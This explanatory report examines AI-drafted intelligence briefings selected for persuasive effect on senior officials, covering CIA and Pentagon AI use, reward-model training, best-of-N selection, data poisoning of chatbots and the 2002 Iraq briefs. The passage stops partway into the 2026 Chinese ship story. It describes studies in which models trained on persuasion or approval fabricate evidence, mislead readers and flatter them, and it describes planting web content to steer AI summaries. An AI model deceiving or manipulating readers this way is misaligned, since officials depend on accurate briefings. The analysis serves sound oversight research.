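# AI-Drafted Briefings Tuned for Persuasion and the Judgment of Senior National Security Officials

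## How briefings reach senior officials and where AI now drafts them

A briefing is a short document or talk that describes a situation to a senior official and gives its writers' level of confidence. An options paper sets out what the official could do about the situation, with costs, risks and usually a recommendation. Heads of government, ministers and generals base many national security decisions on such papers because they have only minutes for subjects their staffs follow for years. Governments, most visibly that of the United States, have begun to let AI systems write parts of these papers.

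A drafting process can select text for its accuracy or for its effect on the reader, such as whether the official believes it, likes it, or picks the option it favours. These aims often agree, but problems arise when they conflict. Most of the relevant experiments tested members of the public, simulated readers, or others who were not senior officials, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to senior officials. Public information about AI drafting inside governments comes mostly from officials describing their own programmes in speeches, and none of it measures how the drafts affect readers.

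### From raw report to senior official

This invented example uses the American system because most of the public detail is American. An agent inside a foreign navy tells her CIA handler that two submarine crews have had their leave cancelled. The handler writes up the conversation as a raw report for headquarters. Instead of the agent's name, the report has a line on what access she has and whether her past reporting proved accurate. It also omits most of the handler's impressions, such as that she seemed frightened or that she asked for more money this time.

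At headquarters an analyst reads the report alongside an intercept, satellite images, the local press and several dozen other items that arrived the same morning. Perhaps four of them end up in the draft. It opens with a key judgment, a sentence that states the conclusion and how likely it is, in this case that the navy is probably preparing an unannounced exercise. The analyst leaves out reports that don't fit any explanation, along with most of the rejected alternatives. The analyst is often the only author who has read all the source material.

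An editor then shortens the analyst's draft, moves the conclusion up and takes out the jargon. Sourcing may shrink to a phrase like "according to a clandestine source". The editor can open the reports the analyst cited but can't easily spot the ones the analyst left out.

The draft then goes through coordination, in which analysts at other agencies agree, object, or ask for different wording. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, may think war preparations are more likely than an exercise. They can check the draft against their own reporting, which makes coordination the best chance of catching an omission. The agencies also negotiate over how to handle a dissent, which may get its own sentence or be replaced by a vaguer verb that every agency can accept.

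The front office handles the paper last. It includes the leaders who release the paper and the aides who manage the receiving official's day. They decide whether the paper goes to the official at all, and whether she gets the full page or one paragraph. The key judgment nearly always stays in, but the passage on alternative explanations is often cut, and few aides see any sourcing beyond what the text contains. The official has the authority to request almost any of the underlying reports but hardly ever has time to read one, so in practice she can check the briefing only by questioning the person who delivers it.

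The President's Daily Brief is the best-known real product of this kind. Beth Sanner, who once ran it and later briefed the president in person, called it a classified newspaper in The Cipher Brief's *Donald Trump and the President’s Daily Brief*. By her account, CIA analysts wrote most of it with the president in mind, and briefers also took it each day to a couple of dozen senior national security officials. In May 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard said she was moving assembly of the brief from the CIA to her own office. The change drew skepticism from people who had worked on the brief, according to The Cipher Brief's *The President’s Daily Brief*.

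Officials also get plenty of information from outside the briefing chain. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, policymakers now get intelligence alongside operational updates, open-source reporting and social media, and often make decisions faster than a daily cycle can deliver intelligence.

### Why a briefing should not recommend

Suppose the president's staff receive the submarine briefing and want to know what to do. A different group, staff officers at the White House or in the Pentagon, then writes an options paper with three choices: say nothing, call in the ambassador, or send a destroyer. The officers take the facts from the briefing, add the drawbacks and risks of each option, and usually state which one the staff prefer.

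By convention, intelligence analysts do not contribute to that second paper. An analyst who wants the destroyer sent has a reason to make the submarines sound more alarming, and the official could not tell how much of the alarm came from the evidence. American agencies have formal analytic standards that require independence from political considerations, but where analysis ends and politics begins is still disputed. In February 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products for failing those standards, according to a CIA press release (2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds of reports from the previous decade. The president appoints that board, so enforcement of the standards is itself partly political.

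This matters for AI drafting because only the recommendation is meant to persuade. A staff officer writing one can ask an AI system for the strongest case for option two as an ordinary part of the job, but the same request would corrupt a briefing. Yet the official may read both documents in one sitting, printed in the same typeface and perhaps drafted by the same software.

### What the software is and how training shapes it

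A large language model, or model for short, is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given "the navy has cancelled leave for two", it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A model can write a page of fluent analysis this way, but the fluency doesn't show that the analysis is correct, because the first round of training rewards likely text, and likely text isn't always true.

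Developers then use post-training to shape how the model answers. They commonly start by training it to imitate examples of good answers, then move to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the answers are scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Over many thousands of rounds, the model shifts towards whatever kinds of answers score highly.

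For some tasks a computer can do the scoring, by running a program or checking a proof. An essay has no such test, so developers often train a second model to do it, called a reward model. People see pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to give each answer a number that reproduces those choices. In the usual form, if answers A and B get the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

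1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. A developer can use the scores in reinforcement learning or, without retraining, have the model write twenty drafts and keep the highest-scoring one.

That formula has no term for truth. Accuracy affects the result only as far as the people marking the pairs noticed and cared about it, and they could not have checked a forecast about submarines for weeks, if ever. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes the output of such models as "convincing but not always correct", which is roughly what one would expect from this kind of training.

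### The CIA

AI entered the American briefing chain at the earliest stage. Ewbank (2024), in a paper for the Aspen Institute, described the CIA using it to sort, translate and transcribe incoming content. These tasks fall well short of drafting a briefing, but an analyst may start the day with material that a machine has already ranked and translated into English.

The move to drafting became public on April 9, 2026, when the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports Ellis as saying that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. It is unclear how much of the work the AI did. Politico's story, reposted by Simple News Channel as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze*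 (2026), called it the agency's "first-ever autonomous intelligence report", and Semafor's was titled *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). SCSP's own record of the event, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, instead uses the term "AI-assisted", which could cover almost anything from minor corrections to drafting the whole report.

Neither Defense One nor Politico gives the report's subject or its readers. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), one commentator's account, attributes the report to the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs agents. If that is right, the document may have been closer to a raw report than to finished analysis, and so several steps further from a senior official. But the attribution is weak evidence, and no other account confirms it. It is safe to conclude only that the CIA has produced at least one report in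 which AI did an unusual share of the writing.

Ellis also said the agency plans to put AI "co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within a couple of years. The AI is meant to help analysts write key judgments, clarify their prose and check drafts against the profession's standards for analysis, but Defense One quoted Ellis as saying, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts." Within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents. According to Politico, Ellis also said that humans would make the key decisions.

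The line between drafting and thinking seems unlikely to hold for key judgments. Most of the analysis is deciding whether to write "probably" or "almost certainly", and whether to lead with the exercise or with the war preparations. The key judgment is also the sentence that remains each time the briefing is shortened. An analyst who edits a machine's key judgment may still do all of that thinking, but she starts from a sentence that already sounds finished.

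Ratcliffe has been less specific. In June he spoke of "widespread adoption of AI" at the CIA and said that only people can decide which path to follow, but he did not mention drafting (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, was more skeptical. He told a conference in November 2026 that automated analysis in the intelligence community "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, 2026). He was talking about replacing the analyst's judgment and accepted that AI speeds up research and queries, so his statement is compatible with a good deal of AI drafting.

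There is much less evidence from outside the United States. According to Semafor, Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024, but that does not show it uses AI to write for ministers.

### The Pentagon

The Pentagon's programme is far larger and easier to document. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. About 80,000 of its people were then using commercial AI tools. By June 2026 the number was 1.5 million, according to Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*). In September a deputy under secretary put it at 1.7 million, of whom about half a million seemed to use the tools nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million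 ‘power users’*). The same week, another official spoke of more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The counts don't match, and they may include people who tried the portal only once. The number of near-daily users is probably a better guide to how much writing people do with the tools.

One confirmed use of AI is drafting the department's reports to Congress, which are close to the briefings at issue here. The department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. Michael described loading the source papers into the tool and getting a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Another official, Jacob Glassman, told a conference about a short-staffed team that had written one of these reports with GenAI.mil and came back a week later calling it the best they had produced in five years. Rogelberg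 notes that Glassman did not say which report it was, and that the quality of the department's AI work is an open question. The team was also judging its own report, and the tool had just spared it the labour. No one has published a check of that report's facts against an older one's, and a model with this kind of post-training should be able to produce a draft that reads unusually well whether or not the content improved.

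On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model to the portal. A dispute over contract terms had kept Anthropic's Claude off the portal. Vincent reports that all three models on the portal are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and that the department expects its version of ChatGPT to support document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The planning and policy work could well include options papers, but it could not include the President's Daily Brief or any other classified briefing as long as the portal stays unclassified.

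That limit may not last. The official who gave Harper's figure of 1.7 million also said the department would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. A presidential memo in June also told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

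### Whether AI text has reached the top

No published account of the CIA's report or of GenAI.mil names a cabinet member who read an AI-written draft. We can infer that some probably have, given the half a million heavy users below them. Some intelligence veterans want a barrier between AI drafts and senior officials. According to SCSP's summary of the April event, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued that analysts should experiment widely without exposing policymakers to unrefined output.

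The one reported case involving a head of government bypassed the barrier altogether. In December 2025, Elon Musk came to the Oval Office, and President Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company. One question was how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. American forces seized Maduro the following month, there were celebrations in the streets, and Trump reportedly came away thinking Grok was ingenious. The story comes from TIME's interview with Trump in *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), and *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the passage.

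The account of the answer comes from one unnamed official, and the order of events does not show that the answer influenced the decision. The text was also not a briefing, because no analyst had assessed it, no second agency had seen it, and there were no underlying reports for the reader to request. The president then seems to have judged the source by a single forecast that came true, though many human analysts might have made the same forecast.

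Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump about the episode in October 2026. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that their letter also cited a near-miss in which the military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. Raskin and Garcia argue that the president's prompts and the chatbot's answers are presidential records, which the law requires the White House to keep. The National Archives says federal agency staff should keep AI output when they rely on it for a decision, but it lets each agency judge when that has happened. An agency that interprets reliance narrowly will keep the final paper but not the draft, so no one will be able to tell later which sentences a model wrote.

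## What it means to tune a briefing for impact

An impact-tuned draft comes from a process that selects text for its effect on the reader's beliefs, approval or choices. Tone doesn't reliably show whether a draft was tuned, because an alarming paragraph may only reflect alarming evidence. A dry paragraph full of "possibly" is impact-tuned if someone kept it because cautious wording makes the official reading it more trusting.

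A drafting process selects for impact if it would choose a less accurate draft over a more accurate one when the less accurate draft would sway the official more. Most real processes probably give some weight to both accuracy and effect, so tuning is a matter of degree. The finished briefing isn't enough to apply this test. An investigator would also want the prompts, the rejected drafts and some account of the model's training, which the agency may not have kept.

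### Belief shift and accuracy

Belief shift is the probability a reader gives a claim after reading, minus the probability she gave it before. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026) uses this measure in simulated trials, where one model plays the prosecutor and another plays a juror who reports a probability of conviction after every turn. The paper scores the prosecutor's methods separately, because belief shift doesn't measure whether the prosecutor argued honestly. Both logical argument and misrepresentation of the evidence were associated with larger shifts in these trials.

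An accurate briefing must contain true sentences and also bring the reader's final belief close to what the full evidence supports. Suppose the official puts the chance that the foreign navy is preparing for war at 10%, and an analyst who had read every report would say 30%. A draft that takes her to 30% has a belief shift of 20 points and leaves no error, while one that takes her to 70% has a belief shift of 60 points and leaves an error of 40 points. Persuading her makes her estimate more accurate until it reaches 30%. Beyond that, it makes her estimate less accurate, but a process that rewards only belief shift will keep pushing it higher. If she had started at 60%, an accurate draft would have lowered her estimate, and a process tuned to raise alarm would have scored that as a failure.

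Belief shift is also much easier to measure. Two survey questions can measure it in a minute, while the truth about the submarines may take months to emerge, or may never emerge. A team that wants a metric to improve will therefore be tempted to use belief shift.

### How a process comes to select for impact

A developer can tune for impact deliberately by using belief shift as the reward in reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues did this, adding a small bonus for correct formatting, and their models invented far more evidence as a result. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also trained models this way and found that even a small one became much more persuasive. Both teams used AI models as the readers during training. No public account of the CIA's or the Pentagon's tools describes such training, though an agency that buys a commercial model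 may not know everything its developer rewarded.

Training on readers' approval is far more common, and it can make a model persuasive without anyone intending it, because the reward model learns its raters' mistakes along with their preferences. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave freelance readers three minutes to judge a model's answers about a long passage. After the model was trained on approval, readers accepted more of its answers, but the answers were barely more correct. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent support for wrong ones. That model was small and is now old, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar trade-off with simulated voters, even when they told the models to stay truthful. An agency could create the same problem without noticing, by logging which drafts the front office accepts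 unchanged and training the next model on those. An official who likes short, confident papers would then get more of them, regardless of how strong the evidence was.

A staff officer can also tune a draft with no training at all. She asks for twelve versions of a key judgment and keeps the most striking. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that picking the best of several drafts and training on approval have much the same effect, since both make high-scoring drafts more likely to reach the reader. In an idealised form of training, each draft's probability gets multiplied by e^(βr) and then rescaled, where r is the draft's score and β is the strength of the training. When someone picks the best of N drafts, the multiplier is

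N × U^(N−1),

where U is the share of possible drafts that score no higher. With twelve drafts, one at the very top becomes twelve times as likely to reach the official, and one in the middle (U = 0.5) becomes about 170 times less likely.

When a staff officer picks the most striking of several drafts, any fault that is more common among striking drafts becomes more likely to appear in her choice as the number of drafts grows. Suppose one draft in ten overstates the threat, and an overstated draft always looks more striking than a sound one. If she takes the first draft, she has a 10% chance of passing on an overstatement. If she picks from twelve, the chance is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. The model is the same in both cases, and she may sincerely think she chose the clearest version.

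One way to tune a briefing for impact is to generate several drafts and choose the most persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, automated this choice in conversations with British adults about politics, using a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies. This helped open models more than commercial frontier models, possibly because the frontier models' replies varied less. A staff officer choosing among twelve near-identical drafts can't do much harm, but asking for twelve different angles gives the officer a wider range of both good and bad drafts to choose from.

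### Planting material for AI summaries

Outsiders can influence a draft without access to the model or the agency. Klonick and DiResta (2026) explain in *Invisible Source Skew* that AI answers draw on the text a model learned from and on the pages it looks up while answering. Someone who puts material on the open web might get it into either. INSS, an Israeli research institute, points out in a report on data poisoning that the final reader may never see the original. An analyst who would dismiss a claim on a Russian propaganda site may accept it in a neutral-sounding summary.

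There is good evidence that governments and their contractors are trying to influence what chatbots say. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions. The firm's "Project 2026" called for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks that would shape what people and chatbots treat as true. According to one planning document, the firm had created 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month. Contractors like to impress their clients, so the targets are weak evidence of results. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) reports on an Israel-funded think tank that publishes AI-written essays so that chatbots will pick them up.

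Planted web content can influence AI answers, at least on consumer topics. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* recounts a Chinese state television investigation in which researchers posted many fake reviews online of a nonexistent fitness tracker, the Apollo-9. Chatbots were recommending it within hours. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) simulated attacks in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* and found that adding a sentence or so to one frequently used page could earn a citation in 38% to 51% of AI research reports on a topic.

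The evidence on war and politics is mixed. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 audit in the *Misinformation Review*, put questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots and found that only 5% of 416 answers supported the false claim. It attributes most failures to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover, and finds little sign that planted content caused them. But *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published by the Global Disinformation Index in 2026, found that two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers.

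Much of the gap comes from what the two audits counted and which topics they covered. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. The share of all answers that presented the claim as true works out at about 34% for Mistral Large and 20% for Claude Sonnet 5. GDI also chose only topics with little or no mainstream coverage, while the earlier audit included claims that the press had widely debunked. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russia had not, but in one of eight runs Mistral answered yes, citing the Russian defence ministry. In another run, it found no evidence that Russia had taken the village.

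National security staff often ask about places like Volnoye, so the higher figures probably fit them better, although they also have classified sources that a chatbot lacks. Blocking known propaganda sites may not solve the problem. When GDI kept 191 such sites out of Claude's search results, Claude still agreed with the false claims about as often, but the test was too small to be conclusive. None of these studies tracked whether a planted claim reached a government briefing.

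A planted claim makes a draft impact-tuned even if everyone at the agency was careful, because an outsider selected the text for its effect on whoever read the summary. If the model repeats a false rumour that nobody planted, and nobody selected the draft for its effect, that is an ordinary error, even though the briefing might contain the same sentence in both cases.

### The arithmetic of a slanted warning

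*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how selection can influence a reader who reasons perfectly. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. The prosecutor can choose what to investigate but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. The same reasoning applies to a briefing.

A threat is real with probability 0.3. The official acts if she thinks the probability is 0.5 or higher, and the drafter wants her to act every time. With no briefing, she stays at 0.3 and never acts. With a perfect briefing, she acts in the 30% of cases where the threat is real. The drafter can double that. He always warns when the threat is real, and he also warns in 3/7 of the cases where it isn't. The chance of a warning is then

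0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Half of the warnings are false, so an official who knows this policy sees a 0.5 probability that any given warning is true. That is just enough to make her act. If the drafter gave any more false warnings, the probability would fall below 0.5 and she would ignore all warnings.

| Drafter | How often he warns | Share of warnings that are false | How often the official decides correctly |
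|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70% |
| Perfect | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Neutral, with 10% false alarms | 37% | 19% | 93% |
| Tuned to make her act | 60% | 50% | 70% |

The last row is the troubling one because the official decides correctly no more often with the tuned briefing than without it. This is despite the briefing containing information, since there is certainly no threat when this drafter is silent.

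All of that assumes she knows the policy. Suppose instead that she takes the drafter to be neutral, with a warning for every real threat and a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. When a warning arrives, she works out

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.81.

The correct figure is still 0.5, so the distortion is 31 points. In this example she would have acted anyway, but if the decision were a military strike that she would order only at 0.8 or higher, she would now order it when the correct figure is 0.5. Her trust also removes the only limit on the drafter, because he could warn every time and she would still believe 0.81 when the correct figure was 0.3.

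She might eventually notice, because she expects warnings in 37% of cases and gets them in 60%. The difference would be obvious over hundreds of cases. But in ten cases she would expect about four warnings and get about six, which could easily be luck, and few officials face even ten comparable crises.

Real officials are likely to fall somewhere between full knowledge and full trust. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a later paper in the same tradition, models a reader who can't tell whether someone influenced an official report. If our official thought the drafter was equally likely to be neutral or tuned, a warning would bring her estimate to about 0.62. That estimate would be sensible if half of her drafters really were tuned, but it would still be 12 points too high whenever the drafter was tuned.

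### Neighbouring problems

A model can invent an intercept without having been rewarded for doing so, because intercepts appear in such reports. Wei and colleagues separate fabrication, which adds evidence that isn't in the file, from misrepresentation, which distorts evidence that is. They also ask the model afterwards whether its invented claim is true, and class the fabrication as deception if the answer is no and as hallucination if the answer is yes. Even a hallucination can result from tuning, though, since their models got worse at recognising fabrications as the persuasion training went on. The direction of the errors over many drafts is a better clue to whether tuning caused them. Errors from a tuned process lean towards whatever the process rewards, but a lean isn't proof of tuning, because a model that learned from lopsided sources will lean too.

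Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, overlaps with tuning but isn't the same thing. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as affirming the user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. Selecting the drafts that officials approve of can easily produce it. But a flattering draft may leave an official's beliefs unchanged, so a measure of belief shift would miss it, while a draft tuned to change her mind has to tell her she is wrong.

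Politicised analysis normally involves a person who bends the analysis towards a policy. The 2007 version of the American rule against it, quoted in FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* (2007), barred distortion "with the intent of supporting or advocating" a policy, political viewpoint or audience. A reward model has no such intent, so a slanted draft could have passed. A later version of the directive, ODNI's *ICD 203*, requires that assessments be neither "distorted by, nor shaped for, advocacy" of a particular audience, agenda or policy viewpoint. "Shaped for" seems to cover drafts from a model trained to promote a policy. It fits less well when the model has learned only that confident drafts get approved, because those drafts aren't written to advocate anything.

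Open advocacy in an options paper is legitimate because the official knows that the staff have made the best case for option two. She can discount it, just as she could discount warnings from a drafter whose policy she knew. She loses that protection if the same process also shaped the paper's summary of the facts, which she will probably read as a briefing.

### Two hard cases

Suppose an analyst opens a briefing with the sentence "If this is not an exercise, both submarines could be within range of the fleet by Friday." She puts this vivid sentence first so that the official will keep reading, but she has already worked out the sailing time and would have written "in three weeks" if that had been the answer. The draft isn't impact-tuned in the sense used here, because she chose the wording for its effect but the content for its accuracy. A model trained to shift readers' beliefs could produce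 the same sentence and happen to be right. The official wouldn't be misled by that briefing but would have no reason to trust the model's next one.

The other case is a draft in which every sentence is true. Say the analyst has twelve equally strong reports, six that point to war and six that point to an exercise. They cancel out, so her estimate of the chance of war stays at 30%. The draft quotes four of the reports that point to war. If each one doubles the odds of war, an official who takes the four for a fair sample goes from 30% to 87%. Cheng and You base their experiments on the possibility that a model can sway a reader by choosing what to reveal, without deceiving anyone. A drafter whose reader never sees the other eight reports has more freedom than Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who can't hide a result once he has it.

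### Whether all good briefing is persuasive

An experienced briefer might object that tuning a briefing for impact is already her job. A briefing that changes nobody's mind has wasted the official's time, and analysts have always written for a particular reader. Cheng and You cite economists who argued that even people with an agenda supply useful information. On this view, a model that learns how to get through to a busy minister has learned the briefer's craft.

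An accurate paper doesn't shift an official's beliefs or inform her if she doesn't finish it. Selecting drafts for clarity, or for whether she can repeat the main point an hour later, would often improve accuracy in the sense used here. But a good briefer stops once the official's belief matches the evidence, while a process that scores drafts by how far they move her belief still rewards moving it further.

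The objection does show that the problem is older than AI. A manager who promotes analysts based on how often the president asks about their articles is also selecting for impact, but the process is slower and the analysts can refuse to write what they don't believe.

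## Two misleading reports: Iraq's weapons in 2002 and a Chinese ship in 2026

Two real cases resemble the problem of a briefing tuned for impact. In 2002, CIA analysts wrote alarming daily briefs about Iraq for President George W. Bush and his senior officials, without any AI. In 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to produce a report on a Chinese ship, and US forces nearly boarded the ship. The evidence on Iraq comes from an official inquiry with access to classified documents, while the evidence on the ship comes from four anonymous people who talked to CNN.

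### The daily briefs and the estimate

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, on Iraq. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no substantial stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The agencies were right about little except that some Iraqi missiles could fly further than the United Nations allowed.

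Bush appointed a commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out what had gone wrong. In its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction harshly criticized the estimate but called the daily briefs "even more misleading". These were the President's Daily Brief and a companion for a wider circle of officials. They contained much the same intelligence as the estimate, but the commission found them, if anything, more alarmist and less nuanced.

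Each item in the President's Daily Brief was a short article under a headline meant to catch the reader's eye. *Case Study*, the commission's chapter on Iraq, points out that such short articles have little room to express doubt and that headlines have none. Some headlines were more alarming than the text underneath. The estimate's title, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), was loaded too, but at 90 pages the estimate had plenty of room for qualifications.

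The briefs also came every day. The commission thought that a steady run of articles on one topic gave an impression of confirming evidence, even when all the reports came from the same source. Suppose an official thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true. A report that should double the odds would bring her to 46%. If the same report appears in four articles and she counts each as new evidence, she ends at 87%, which is 41 points too high, even though every article described the report correctly.

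This repetition could happen without anyone planning it. CIA analysts often couldn't tell from the raw reports whether they came from one source or several. Senior readers also added to it. When one of them asked the briefer a follow-up question, the answer typically went out in the same format as the original article, so one official's question could make a topic look more important to all the others.

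The commission found that the daily briefs credited several sources for claims that relied very heavily on one. The briefs also included claims from a known fabricator, months after a notice about him had gone out. In other cases, officials received a report suggesting that Iraq had weapons but never received later information that cast doubt on it.

The estimate had some of the same faults. It didn't make clear how far its biological weapons judgments depended on one man, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up. Confidence in one judgment also raised confidence in others. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reporting on biological weapons pushed them back. The estimate's length may also have suggested that there was a lot of evidence.

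Still, a careful reader of the estimate could find warnings about how little the agencies knew. They admitted in the first paragraph that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes. They gave a blunter warning only on page 13, after twice stating that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme: they knew even less about that programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War.

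### Where the dissents stood

Three groups disagreed with parts of the estimate, and its Key Judgments, the summary at the front, recorded all three dissents.

| Who dissented | What they disputed | Where the dissent stood |
|---|---|---|
| State Department intelligence bureau | That the evidence showed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Two paragraphs at the end of the Key Judgments, with a pointer in the first paragraph, and a longer annex |
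| Department of Energy | That Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for that programme | One sentence in brackets, after the majority view |
| Air Force intelligence director | That Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons | One bullet point in a list of majority judgments |

All three were closer to the truth than the majority. The tubes mattered most. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Energy Department, home of the government's nuclear experts, thought they were for artillery rockets. The investigators who went into Iraq after the invasion agreed with the Energy Department.

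But the Energy Department sided with the majority on the main question because it thought Iraq's other purchases and activities were enough to show a nuclear programme. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed they would not have reached that judgment without the tubes. A reader who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of their importance should have concluded that the case for a nuclear programme failed. The phrase "most agencies" hid this because it grouped together agencies whose reasons were incompatible.

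According to *Case Study*, the CIA told senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, but added that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi cover story. An official who read that could know about the dissent and still have little reason to take it seriously.

### Whether the daily briefs were impact-tuned

The commission wrote that the daily reports "seemed to be 'selling' intelligence" to keep their readers, above all the president, interested. That comes close to describing a process that selects text for its effect on the reader. It doesn't by itself make a brief impact-tuned, since a vivid sentence can also be accurate. But when a headline goes beyond its own article, the editor had the more accurate version on the same page and chose something stronger. At least some of the headlines therefore seem to fit the definition.

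The case is weaker for the rest of the text. Any one-page article loses nuance, whatever its editor intends. The commission was also tentative about the "selling", and it isn't clear how many articles it saw. *Case Study* describes unfettered access to the daily articles on Iraq's weapons in one place, but limited access and "only a limited cross-section" of the product in another.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment, and the CIA's ombudsman had reached the same conclusion. Every analyst the commission asked denied bending to pressure. Such denials aren't very strong evidence, since few people would admit to slanting an assessment before a war. But the analysts probably believed what they wrote, given that several of the errors pointed to carelessness. The Army's rocket experts, for example, had told the CIA that the tubes were poor material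 for rockets without finding out what Iraq's rockets required.

Even when analysts write only what they believe, their managers can approve just the drafts they like, much as a staff officer keeps the most striking of twelve drafts. Analysts at the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence described managers who rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that didn't. In a staff survey in April 2004, 17% of that centre's analysts said some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones. Across the CIA's whole analysis directorate the figure was 23%, so the problem wasn't limited to work on Iraq.

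Prados, however, concludes in *U.S. Intelligence and Iraq WMD*, a collection of declassified documents, that newer evidence tends to support the charge that the intelligence was politicised. He cites a Senate committee report from June 2008 that compared officials' public statements with the intelligence. That comparison addresses a partly separate question, since officials can exaggerate in public what analysts sincerely told them in private.

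### What the commission could not conclude about decisions

Bush's order did not authorise the commission to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The commission interviewed many policymakers, but only to learn how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments, so it never tested whether the daily briefs affected the decision to invade. It formally concluded that the President's Daily Brief "likely conveyed a greater sense of certainty" than the evidence warranted. The commission inferred this from the text of the articles, and nobody measured what Bush or anyone else believed before and after reading them.

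Better briefs might not have changed the basic message either. The commission thought that an estimate based openly on Iraq's past behaviour would have been far more defensible but still wrong. If so, the headlines and repetition probably made officials surer of something they would have believed anyway. That added certainty could still matter a great deal to a president deciding whether to go to war or wait for more inspections, but the commission's evidence can't show whether it did.

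The commission's own findings later got similar treatment. In November 2005, the White House (2005) was arguing that Congress had seen much the same intelligence as the president. In a heading on a page it published, it reported that the commission had found the intelligence in the daily brief not "markedly different" from the estimate. The heading was defensible, but a reader who stopped there would have missed the commission's complaint about attention-grabbing headlines, which came later in the quotation below it.

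### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the second story for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command was working with intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.

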